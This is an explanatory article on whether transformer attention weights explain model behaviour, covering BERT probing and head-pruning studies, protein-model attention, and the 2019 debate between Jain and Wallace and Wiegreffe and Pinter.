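# What attention weights reveal about transformers: the critique from BERT research, probing and diagnostic tests

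## What is an attention weight, and why was it read as an explanation?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a text by letting each position in it draw on other positions. BERT, the GPT series and most other language models since 2018 have this design. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly one position draws on another, and the network computes new weights for every text. The weights are easy to extract and draw as lines between words, and many researchers read these drawings as an account of how the model works. Since 2019, others have objected that the drawings explain much less than they seem to. The disagreement is about what the weights do inside the network, which takes only a little mathematics to describe.

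### Inside one layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the base version. It adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence, because attention alone doesn't account for word order. The resulting vector at each position is called its hidden state, and each layer of the network updates all the hidden states.

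The updating starts in units called attention heads. A head multiplies each hidden state by three matrices, learned in training, and so obtains three shorter vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. The names suggest a search, in which a query meets a set of keys and the values are what comes back. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and divides by √d, where d is the length of a key. The result is the attention score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the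 whole operation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose a position has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions, whose value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

| Position | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33). Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give exactly the same weights, because softmax responds only to the differences between scores. The weights also sum to 1 whatever the text, so a head has to place its full unit of weight somewhere even when nothing in the text suits it. (Many papers say "attention score" when they mean the weight. Strictly, the score is the raw number before softmax.)

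The division by √d affects how sharp the weights are. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Longer vectors therefore produce larger scores, and large scores make softmax give nearly all the weight to one position, which leaves almost no gradient for training.

An attention map is the table of one head's weights for one input, with a row for each position that draws information and a column for each position it draws from. The original transformer has eight heads in each layer, and each has its own matrices and so its own map. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, multiplies the result by another learned matrix and adds the product to the hidden state that came in. This addition, called the residual connection, carries the old hidden state forward whatever the attention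 weights are. The layer then rescales the sum and passes it to the feed-forward block, which expands each position's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and maps the result back to 512. A second residual connection and another rescaling complete the layer.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately, so attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. This accounts for much of the appeal of attention maps. To match a pronoun with the noun it stands for, a model has to move information from the noun to the pronoun, and only attention heads can do this.

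### BERT and the GPT-style models

The translation model has two halves: an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation one token at a time. Most later language models keep only one of them. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, kept the encoder, in which every position can attend to (give weight to) every other, on both its left and its right. They trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, mainly by having it fill gaps. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with a mask marker, swapped some for random tokens and left the rest unchanged, and the model had to predict the originals. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019), the word "born" is missing from a sentence about George Bush, between "was" and "in Connecticut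 in 1946", and the evidence for it lies on both sides of the gap. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage had followed another in the source text. Anyone could then fine-tune the model by training it a little further on labelled examples of a particular task.

The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so one input yields 144 attention maps. For a passage of 128 tokens, these maps contain about 2.4 million weights. A paper that prints one or two maps is therefore showing a small selection.

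GPT-style models, which include today's chat models, keep the decoder. They learn to predict the next token, so each position may attend only to itself and earlier positions. The network masks later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. A decoder's attention map therefore has only zeros above the diagonal. Masking the third position in the example above would raise the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, although their scores would stay the same. Devlin and colleagues gave BERT's base version the same size as OpenAI's first GPT, and describe the two as nearly identical apart from the masking of attention.

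### How the weights became explanations

Researchers were interpreting attention weights before the transformer existed. Early neural translation systems encoded the whole source sentence as a single vector and did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead let the decoder take a new weighted sum over the source positions for each word it produced, with softmax weights of the kind just described. They plotted the weights as a grid of grey squares, with English along one side and French along the other. For "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne", the bright squares match "zone" with "Area", "économique" with "Economic" and "européenne" with "European", reversing the English order. They wrote that such a grid shows which source positions "were considered more important"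 for each translated word.

The idea was reasonable in this setting, because there was one attention step between the two languages and translators can judge independently which words correspond. But each source vector already held information about the whole sentence, especially the words around its own position, so a weight on "Area" was not a weight on that word alone. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) compared attention with word alignment and found that the two do not always match, because the weights also go to context words that influence the translation.

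Transformers produce many more attention maps than earlier models did, and people kept reading them as explanations. Vaswani and colleagues mention as a "side benefit" that self-attention (attention among the positions of a single text) could make models more interpretable, and their appendix shows heads that link "making" to "more difficult", or "its" to the words it seems to refer back to. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, told Quanta Magazine that the connections were something like a number of overlaid trees, the kind of diagram that pupils draw of a sentence. If the network does build such trees, its attention maps should show the sentence's grammar.

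BERT made the search for explanations urgent. In April 2018 a group led by Sam Bowman of New York University published GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks on which the best systems scored no more than 69 out of 100. BERT reached 80.5 in October. Bowman later recalled to Quanta Magazine that researchers reacted with disbelief and then asked why it had happened. Nobody could explain why the model worked, so its 144 attention maps, which anyone could print, were an obvious place to look.

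Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, gave the standard defence of displaying attention weights. They wrote that attention is naturally interpretable because a weight "has a clear meaning", namely how much one word counts in computing the next representation of another. This describes the formula correctly, but the "next representation" is an intermediate vector, one head's contribution to one layer, and eleven more layers may follow. Someone who asks why the model labelled a review as positive wants an explanation of its final output. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, trace the popularity of attention as an interpretability tool to this "clear meaning". They add that single heads cannot fully explain a model in which non-linear steps follow the attention, and warn that published visualisations often show cherry-picked examples.

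The *Primer* took its title from a word already in use. *Understanding Representations from Pre-trained Language Models* (Vu, 2019), a lecture at the University of Massachusetts Amherst on 14 November 2019, had "BERTology" as a heading. The word covers research into what BERT and similar models encode and how they work. Some studies examine attention maps, while others train small classifiers on the hidden states or test the model's predictions for masked words. Hugging Face's *基于BERT进行的相关研究(BERTology)*, a page in the Chinese documentation for its library of transformer models, describes functions added to help the new field. They made this research easy by returning every hidden state and every head's attention weights.

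The literature grew faster than surveys could cover it. Rogers recounts in The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* that the first version of the *Primer*, in February 2020, covered about 40 papers. By June there were over a hundred. The final version cites about 150 and stops there because it reached the journal's page limit in August. Rogers adds that it was still not clear why BERT works so well. Meanwhile, *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) extended the method beyond language to transformers trained on protein sequences.

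### Three questions for one map

Some of the later disagreement arose because people asked different questions about the same attention map. For example, a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews might label "The plot is thin, but I loved it" as positive, and one of its attention maps might show a thick line between "loved" and "it".

One question is why the model made this particular prediction, for example whether the label would have been different without "loved". To answer it, we can change something and see whether the prediction changes.

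An attention weight can also be read as evidence of what the model has learned about language. If a head links verbs to their objects in thousands of sentences, each link is one instance of a regularity, and a linguist can use a labelled corpus to check how far that regularity holds. For this purpose, it does not matter whether the head contributed to the label the model gave a particular sentence. Clark and colleagues say they are studying what the model has learned. They cite the objection that attention often fails to explain predictions, and reply that finding a head that has learned a syntactic relation is important even if the model does not always use that head in a later task.

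Another question is which algorithm the model uses. It may tally favourable and unfavourable words, or it may let whatever follows "but" override what came before. Both procedures can label this review as positive, and an attention line from "loved" to "it" does not show which one the model used. In The Gradient, Rogers described a hope of this kind, that reducing BERT to the heads it needs would reveal functions that help explain how the whole model works.

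### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards that many papers had conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

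An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because they would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, but none of the highlights would show what the model relied on. They conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that a method's reputation for being "inherently interpretable" has to be checked, and they give attention as an example.

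Checking requires a more exact definition than "reflects how the model reached its output", and recent papers define faithfulness differently. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if removing the components it marks as important harms performance in proportion. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness by whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. The random highlights would fail that test because they contain no information about what the model would do with a slightly different text. But an explanation could pass it by describing the model's behavior well while getting the mechanism wrong.

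*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ties faithfulness to interventions, which are deliberate changes made to see what happens to the output. The importance scores must predict the effects of these changes to within a stated tolerance, and the changes must be of a kind that training has prepared the model to handle. The second condition is needed because deleting a word from a sentence may leave text unlike anything in the training data, and the model's behaviour on such text is a poor guide to how it normally works.

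Jacovi and Goldberg also caution against demanding perfect faithfulness. Any explanation simplifies, so every method will misrepresent the model on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. On that view, neither a few failures nor a few appealing examples can settle whether attention maps are faithful explanations.

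Attention maps are still heavily used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still names them as the most-cited candidate for tracing a transformer's output back to its input. The critique is that a large attention weight need not mean a large influence on the output. The weight correctly describes one step in one head, but the output also depends on the value vectors, the residual connections, the feed-forward blocks and all the later layers. Very different weights can also lead to the same output, so a map may be plausible to a human reader without being faithful to the model's computation.

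## What did researchers find in BERT's attention maps?

In 2019 several groups measured what all of BERT's heads do across hundreds or thousands of texts, instead of printing one or two attention maps. They found heads whose largest weights follow particular grammatical relations, and they found that a great deal of attention goes to tokens with no linguistic content. When they removed heads, most turned out to be dispensable. BERT is now a small and old model, so these findings are mostly of historical interest. But people still infer what a head does from its attention map, and researchers first tested that inference properly in the BERT studies.

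Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each. BERT's input format puts a separator token after each of a passage's two paragraphs. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to these separators. Evenly spread attention would have given the two separators in a 128-token passage a combined 1/64 of the total. Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to the separators when its function doesn't apply to anything in the passage.

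Other heads attended according to position. On average, four put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their weight so widely that they rarely put more than 10% on any single word.

### Heads that match grammatical relations

To look for grammar, Clark and colleagues used *Wall Street Journal* sentences annotated with grammatical dependencies. In these annotations, every word except the main one depends on one other word, its parent. In "She bought a car", the parent of "car" is "bought", because "car" is its direct object, and the parent of "a" is "car". (Linguists call the parent a "head", which is unrelated to attention heads.) For each attention head, they counted how often a word gave the most weight to its parent, leaving out the special tokens. They also tested the opposite direction,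 from parent to dependent. The test requires no training, so any agreement was already present in BERT.

Because English word order is fairly rigid, a head can match some grammatical links without any sensitivity to grammar. For example, a head that always attends to the next word will find the parent of "a" or "the" about half the time. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed offset for the relation, such as "always pick the next word". In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) did much the same with the large version of BERT, which has 384 heads, but they used a different set of parsed sentences and ignored the direction of each link. The table shows the accuracy of the best head and the best offset, in percent, with Clark and colleagues' results under "base" and Htut and colleagues' under "large".

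| Relation | Base: best head | Base: best offset | Large: best head | Large: best offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

For direct objects, the best head is more than twice as accurate as the best offset in both studies, so a fixed offset doesn't easily explain the result. The advantage is small for adjectives and adverbs. For nouns that modify other nouns, Clark and colleagues' best head was only 0.2 points more accurate than the offset. A BERT with random weights scored between 11% and 22% in Htut and colleagues' comparison, so the patterns come from training, not the architecture.

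Clark and colleagues also found a head that links different mentions of the same person or thing. The word it weighted most heavily was a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Picking the nearest other mention was right 27% of the time, and a simple rule-based system reached 69%.

No single head did well at grammar as a whole. The best one found the right parent for 34.5% of words, against 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues tried to extract a complete tree from each head's map and did little better than a baseline that links each word to its neighbour, even though their procedure started from the correct root. If BERT builds the sentence trees that Jakob Uszkoreit's description suggests, no single head contains them.

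Perhaps the heads contain a fuller analysis between them. To check, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier that takes the weights of all 144 heads and estimates, for each word j, how likely every other word i is to be its parent:

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ [ wₖ αₖ(i, j) + uₖ αₖ(j, i) ] )

Here αₖ(i, j) is the attention weight from word i to word j in head k. Training adjusts only wₖ and uₖ, which determine how much each head counts in each direction. The classifier reached an unlabelled attachment score (UAS) of 61, meaning that it picked the correct parent for 61% of words, whatever the name of the relation. A second version reached 77 by using ready-made word vectors to let the importance of each head depend on the two words. For example, the determiner head could count for more when one of the words was "the".

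The full classifier, which used word vectors and BERT's attention maps, scored 77. A classifier with the same word vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention weights, scored 58. The full classifier scored only 30 when the attention maps came from a mostly random BERT. BERT's maps therefore add about 19 points to what can be worked out from the words and their distance, which is a substantial amount of syntax. A trained classifier can extract this information, but BERT need not combine its heads in the same way. The result was still enough for Clark and colleagues, who wanted to know what BERT had learned and did not try to explain its predictions.

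### Five kinds of attention map

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, started from what the maps look like. They fine-tuned BERT on seven of the GLUE tasks and saw the same five shapes in head after head:

- vertical stripes, where all positions attend to the start marker or a separator
- diagonal lines, where each position attends to the previous or next token
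- a mixture of stripes and diagonals
- blocks, where tokens attend to everything in their own sentence (in tasks with two sentences)
- heterogeneous maps, which vary with the input and have no fixed shape.

The researchers labelled about 400 attention maps by hand and trained an image classifier on them. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). They then ran it on up to 1,000 inputs from each task. The share of heterogeneous maps ranged from 32% on a paraphrase task to 61% on a duplicate-question task.

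Kovaleva and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on the heads that could capture linguistic structure "beyond adjacency and separator tokens". The qualification about adjacency matters because English so often puts subjects and verbs next to each other. As a result, when they searched for heads that link the two, the candidates had diagonal maps. A diagonal map may therefore match the grammar very well, but its shape doesn't show whether the head responds to grammar or to position.

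They also looked for heads that link words related in meaning, in cases where adjacency could not explain the link. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, "agitated" evokes an emotion and "he" is the person who feels it. They collected 473 short sentences in which such pairs were at least two tokens apart, and recorded how much weight each head gave to the link. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with average weights of about 0.2.

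### What happened when researchers removed heads

An attention map does not show whether the model needs the head that produced it. To test whether it does, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads by replacing their attention weights with equal weights for all tokens. A disabled head still passed on an average of the value vectors but lost its learned pattern. Disabling either of the two heads most clearly linked to meaning did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks.

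Some heads seemed to hurt performance. Disabling the right single head improved the score by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task. The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from disabling all 12 heads of the first layer on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. But the RTE validation set has only 277 examples, so this gain amounts to about nine more correct answers, and it was the best result among many combinations of layer and task. On two larger datasets, disabling a whole layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points.

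The disabling experiments also showed that RTE and a sentence-similarity task depended on the same two heads, whose maps had high weights for words that occurred in both sentences. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the models were probably comparing the sentences word by word. They identified the important heads by experiment before using the maps to interpret them, which is safer than starting with an attractive map.

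Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads by setting their outputs to zero, without retraining the model. They first removed the 96 encoder self-attention heads of an English-to-French translation transformer one at a time, measuring translation quality by BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and 4 of those improved it. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they could reduce any one layer to its best head without a significant loss in performance.

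These models still need many of their heads. A head may be dispensable only because another head does the same job, in which case removing both does damage that removing either one alone does not. Michel and colleagues therefore ranked all heads by how sensitive the model's error was to them and removed progressively more of them, starting with the least important. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance fell noticeably, and it fell sharply after that.

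Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, reached a more encouraging result for interpreting heads. They also studied translation, using a model with 48 encoder heads, and first sorted the heads by role. They called a head positional if its largest weight went to the same relative position, such as the next token, at least 90% of the time, and syntactic if it found a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than always picking the best fixed relative position. They also found one head in the first layer that tended to attend to the rarest words in the sentence.

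Voita and colleagues then attached a gate to each encoder head, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output, and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. The gates ended up almost fully open or closed. The decoder was kept fixed so that it could not learn to do what the removed heads had done. On a standard English-to-Russian dataset, removing 38 of the model's 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. On film subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25. The heads with identifiable positional and syntactic roles were removed last, and a subtitle model with 17 heads left still had heads performing every role.

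Voita and colleagues found that interpretable heads matter, while Kovaleva and colleagues found that theirs did not. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also measured importance differently. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that experiments which hold the other heads fixed mostly find no strong connection between having a readable pattern and being important. Experiments that let the remaining heads adapt tend to end up with readable ones, but adapting may change what those heads do. When few heads remained, Voita and colleagues saw some positional heads begin to track grammatical relations as well. Their result shows that a small translation encoder makes good use of syntactic heads, but it is weaker evidence about what each head did in the full model.

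### The heads that survive pruning in BERT

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) tested whether BERT's essential heads would show how it works, a hope Rogers described in The Gradient. They fine-tuned BERT on all nine GLUE tasks and repeatedly removed the 10% of heads with the lowest importance scores, along with feed-forward blocks, as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance. They did this five times per task, each time with a different random starting point for the small output layer that fine-tuning adds.

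The surviving heads varied considerably across the five pruning runs. Agreement between the runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.15 and 0.32. If the pruned models succeeded because certain heads contain linguistic knowledge, roughly the same heads should have survived each time. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so pruning could remove almost any of them with about the same effect. Random selections of heads and feed-forward blocks, matched in size and fine-tuned again, mostly did as well as those chosen by pruning.

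A few heads survived all five runs, and these were the best candidates for linguistic specialists. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky classified these heads' attention maps into the five types defined by Kovaleva and colleagues. The correlation between surviving every run and having a heterogeneous map was practically zero, at 0.015 for attention weights alone and 0.025 when they also took the size of the vectors into account. Many of the surviving heads had plain diagonal maps.

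This is evidence against the idea that BERT does well on GLUE because of a few grammatical heads, but it leaves other possibilities open. A heterogeneous map is only a rough sign of linguistic function, and linguistic knowledge may be spread over combinations of heads. GLUE may also be a poor test of what the heads do, because BERT developed them while predicting missing words, and a head that helps with that might contribute little to classifying film reviews. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky suggest that GLUE tasks may be easy enough to solve without much linguistic knowledge.

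### Does a matching head do grammatical work?

Even if a head links direct objects to their verbs 87% of the time, researchers have to rule out several other explanations before they can conclude that BERT uses it to process direct objects.

The match could be a product of the search, because with 144 heads, two directions and dozens of relations, some head will match some relation by chance. Chance cannot produce a gap as large as 87% against 40% over a whole corpus, but it is a serious concern when the margins are small and the examples few. This concern applies to the two heads that Kovaleva and colleagues found using 473 sentences. Part of the evidence was that both heads lay above the 99th percentile, but one or two of 144 heads will always rank in the top 1%, whatever they do.

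In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) object that earlier studies used different criteria for each role and relied on averages that a few unusual inputs could inflate. They propose scoring every role the same way, by dividing the average weight a head gives to the tokens relevant to that role by the average weight it gives to all tokens. In a 100-token input the average weight is 0.01, so a head that gives its relevant tokens 0.04 each scores 4. They assign a role to a head only if a significance test over 1,000 inputs shows that its mean score is above 3. In one of their examples, a head's average was above 3 but the head failed the test.

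The test used by Pande and colleagues has two weaknesses. They tested 144 heads for four roles at the 5% level, so up to about 29 of the 576 tests per task could succeed by chance. Nearly all the p-values were close to 0 or 1, however, so a stricter level would probably have changed little. The more serious weakness is that the score has no positional baseline. A head that always attends to its neighbours will often attend to grammatically related words, so it can pass the test for a syntactic role. They found that on average 70.9% of the syntactic heads were also local heads, meaning that they favoured nearby tokens. To show convincingly that a head is syntactic, researchers need both this significance test and the fixed-offset comparison that Clark and colleagues used.

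Even a head that passes both tests may contribute nothing to the model's output. Checking this requires intervening on the head and measuring performance on a relevant task. The removal experiments measured translation quality or GLUE scores. None removed the direct-object head and checked whether BERT got worse at handling direct objects, which would have been the natural test of the claim.

Later papers kept a modest version of these findings. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) repeats the finding that certain heads specialise in certain relations but none does well at syntax overall. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) still cites the specialised heads and the ease of pruning heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) adds that treating attention patterns as explanations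 requires caution.

### Attention maps in protein models

Proteins test more cleanly whether attention reflects real structure, because the correct answer is a physical fact that has little to do with word order. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, so some pairs far apart in the chain end up touching. Transformers trained on protein sequences receive only the chain as input. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Jesse Vig and colleagues counted how often a head's large weights (above 0.3) connected amino acids that touch in the folded protein but lie at least six positions apart in the chain. In the best head of one model, 63.2% of the large weights connected such pairs, whereas only 1.3% of all pairs are in contact.

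Vig and colleagues also took precautions that the early BERT studies lacked. They used a stricter significance level to account for the number of heads they examined, and they compared their results with those from randomly shuffled attention weights. They still describe their analyses as "purely associative" and do not claim that attention causes the model's behaviour or explains its predictions.

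An association is enough for some purposes, such as predicting which parts of a protein are in contact. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, used as few as ten proteins of known structure to pick the most informative heads, then averaged those heads' maps to predict contacts in other proteins. The main test used 29 proteins that were published after the model's training data and had no close relatives in a large sequence database. The averaged maps were 9 percentage points more precise than an established method that swaps each amino acid for every alternative and records how the model's predictions change. That method runs the model about 19 times per amino acid, while the attention maps need a single run.

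Both methods scored 30 to 36 points lower on these 29 proteins than on an older benchmark. Thorstenson attributes part of the drop to overlap between the older benchmark and the training data, and part to the new proteins being harder. Both methods also failed on two GPT-style protein models, so the contact patterns may depend on training that, like BERT's, lets a model use both sides of the chain.

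## Do attention weights explain individual predictions?

The BERT studies mostly examined what attention heads have learned. Whether attention explains an individual prediction is a narrower question. If the word "waste" is highlighted in a film review, did the model classify the review as negative because of that word? In 2019, "Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" gave different answers, and much of the later work responds to them. Both papers tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so their results may not hold for BERT or a chat model.

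### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, keeps a running summary and produces a hidden state for each position. One attention layer then computes a weight for each hidden state, adds up the weighted hidden states and passes the sum to a small output layer. These weights are much closer to the prediction than those in BERT's third layer, which has nine more layers above it, so if attention weights explain predictions in any model, they should do so in this one.

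Jain and Wallace trained such models on film reviews, news, tweets about drug side effects, hospital discharge summaries, reading-comprehension questions and pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other. They reasoned that words with large weights should also be important by other measures, and they used two. Leave-one-out importance is how much the output changes when they delete a word. Gradient importance is how much the output changes per small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed.

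Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings of the words agree. It is the share of word pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on about 69% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure, or a range of averages if the classes of a task differ.

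| Task | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: leave-one-out | No context: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The last column comes from a model without a recurrent network, in which each hidden state depends only on the word at its own position. Attention agrees with the gradients much better in this model. Jain and Wallace suspect that a recurrent network lowers the agreement because it can mix information from the whole review into each hidden state, as Bahdanau and colleagues' translation encoder did with a sentence.

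They don't treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth about importance. They also acknowledge that a long text contains many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary order lowers τ. But that noise should also lower the τ between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which is on average more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and either measure. These results don't rule out that attention agrees with the other measures about the few most important words, which are the ones a reader of a highlighted review looks at, and disagrees only about the rest.

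### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also changed the weights directly. They kept a trained model's hidden states, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one film review, the largest weight was on "waste" and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. The median change after shuffling was 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts, including some in which a single word had held most of the weight.

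They then had an optimiser search, text by text, for weights α̃ as different as possible from the original weights α that still left the output almost unchanged:

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(α̃), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε

TVD, the total variation distance, measures the change in the output ŷ. In a yes-or-no task it is simply the change in the predicted probability. Jain and Wallace allowed a change of 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two sets of weights:

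JSD(α̃, α) = ½ Σ α̃ᵢ ln(α̃ᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ αᵢ ln(αᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = ½(α̃ᵢ + αᵢ)

The JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. Reversing the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a JSD of 0.25. The search often produced weights whose JSD from the originals was close to 0.69. For the film review, it produced weights that highlight "was" instead of "waste", yet the model's output is still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the output, so presenting either set of weights as the explanation is misleading.

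The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace think a few words in these summaries indicate the diagnosis almost by themselves.

The optimiser's results are weaker evidence than they look. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so 179 weights feed into a single number, and many combinations of weights can produce the same number (a later section gives the mathematics). The random shuffles are stronger evidence because nobody selected them to preserve the output. If a random shuffle doesn't change the prediction, the original arrangement of weights can't have mattered much to it.

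### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from its hidden states, and it learns to do this jointly with the rest of its computation. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and inserted weights that no trained model had produced, choosing them separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a critic needs a rival model to offer a rival explanation. They also reject the demand that an explanation be unique, since people use attention as "an explanation; not the explanation".

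Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on Jain and Wallace's binary classification tasks, with the same kind of LSTM. One test checked whether a task needs attention by training the model with equal attention weights at every position. Arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they dropped the two news datasets, where equal weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01.

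Next they trained eight copies of each model from different random starting values, to see how much the weights vary without any adversary. On short film-review sentences (the SST dataset), the weights were surprisingly stable. On discharge summaries without diabetes, they already varied considerably, which makes Jain and Wallace's very different weights less remarkable there. But if retraining the same model changes the weights, a map of those weights partly reflects the random starting values.

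The third test used the LSTM's frozen attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately, with no access to its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help the simpler network. The table shows F1 scores for the LSTM and for the simpler network with attention weights from four sources.

| Task | LSTM, own weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple, equal weights | Simple, own weights | Simple, LSTM's weights | Simple, adversary's weights |
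|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia type | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better on every task with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. With the LSTM's weights, it also outscored the LSTM that used equal weights. So the LSTM's attention weights identify words informative for the task.

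The adversary in the last column comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete rival model. Its loss rewards predictions close to the original model's and weights far from the original's:

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The subscript a stands for the adversary and b for the original model, KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and λ sets how much that difference counts. One set of parameters now has to work for all texts, which is much harder than searching separately for each text. They still found adversaries that performed as well with different weights. On IMDB the adversary's weights differed from the original's by an average JSD of 0.615, and its F1 score was 0.905, no worse than the original's. On the diabetes task a JSD of 0.409 did not lower the score, but at 0.646 it fell to 0.690. Jain and Wallace were therefore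 right that the weights can change, but their search exaggerated how freely they can do so.

Most of the adversaries' weights worked poorly in the simple network. The IMDB adversary scored 0.905, but the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, well below its score with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training gives the weights something meaningful that an adversary can't easily reproduce.

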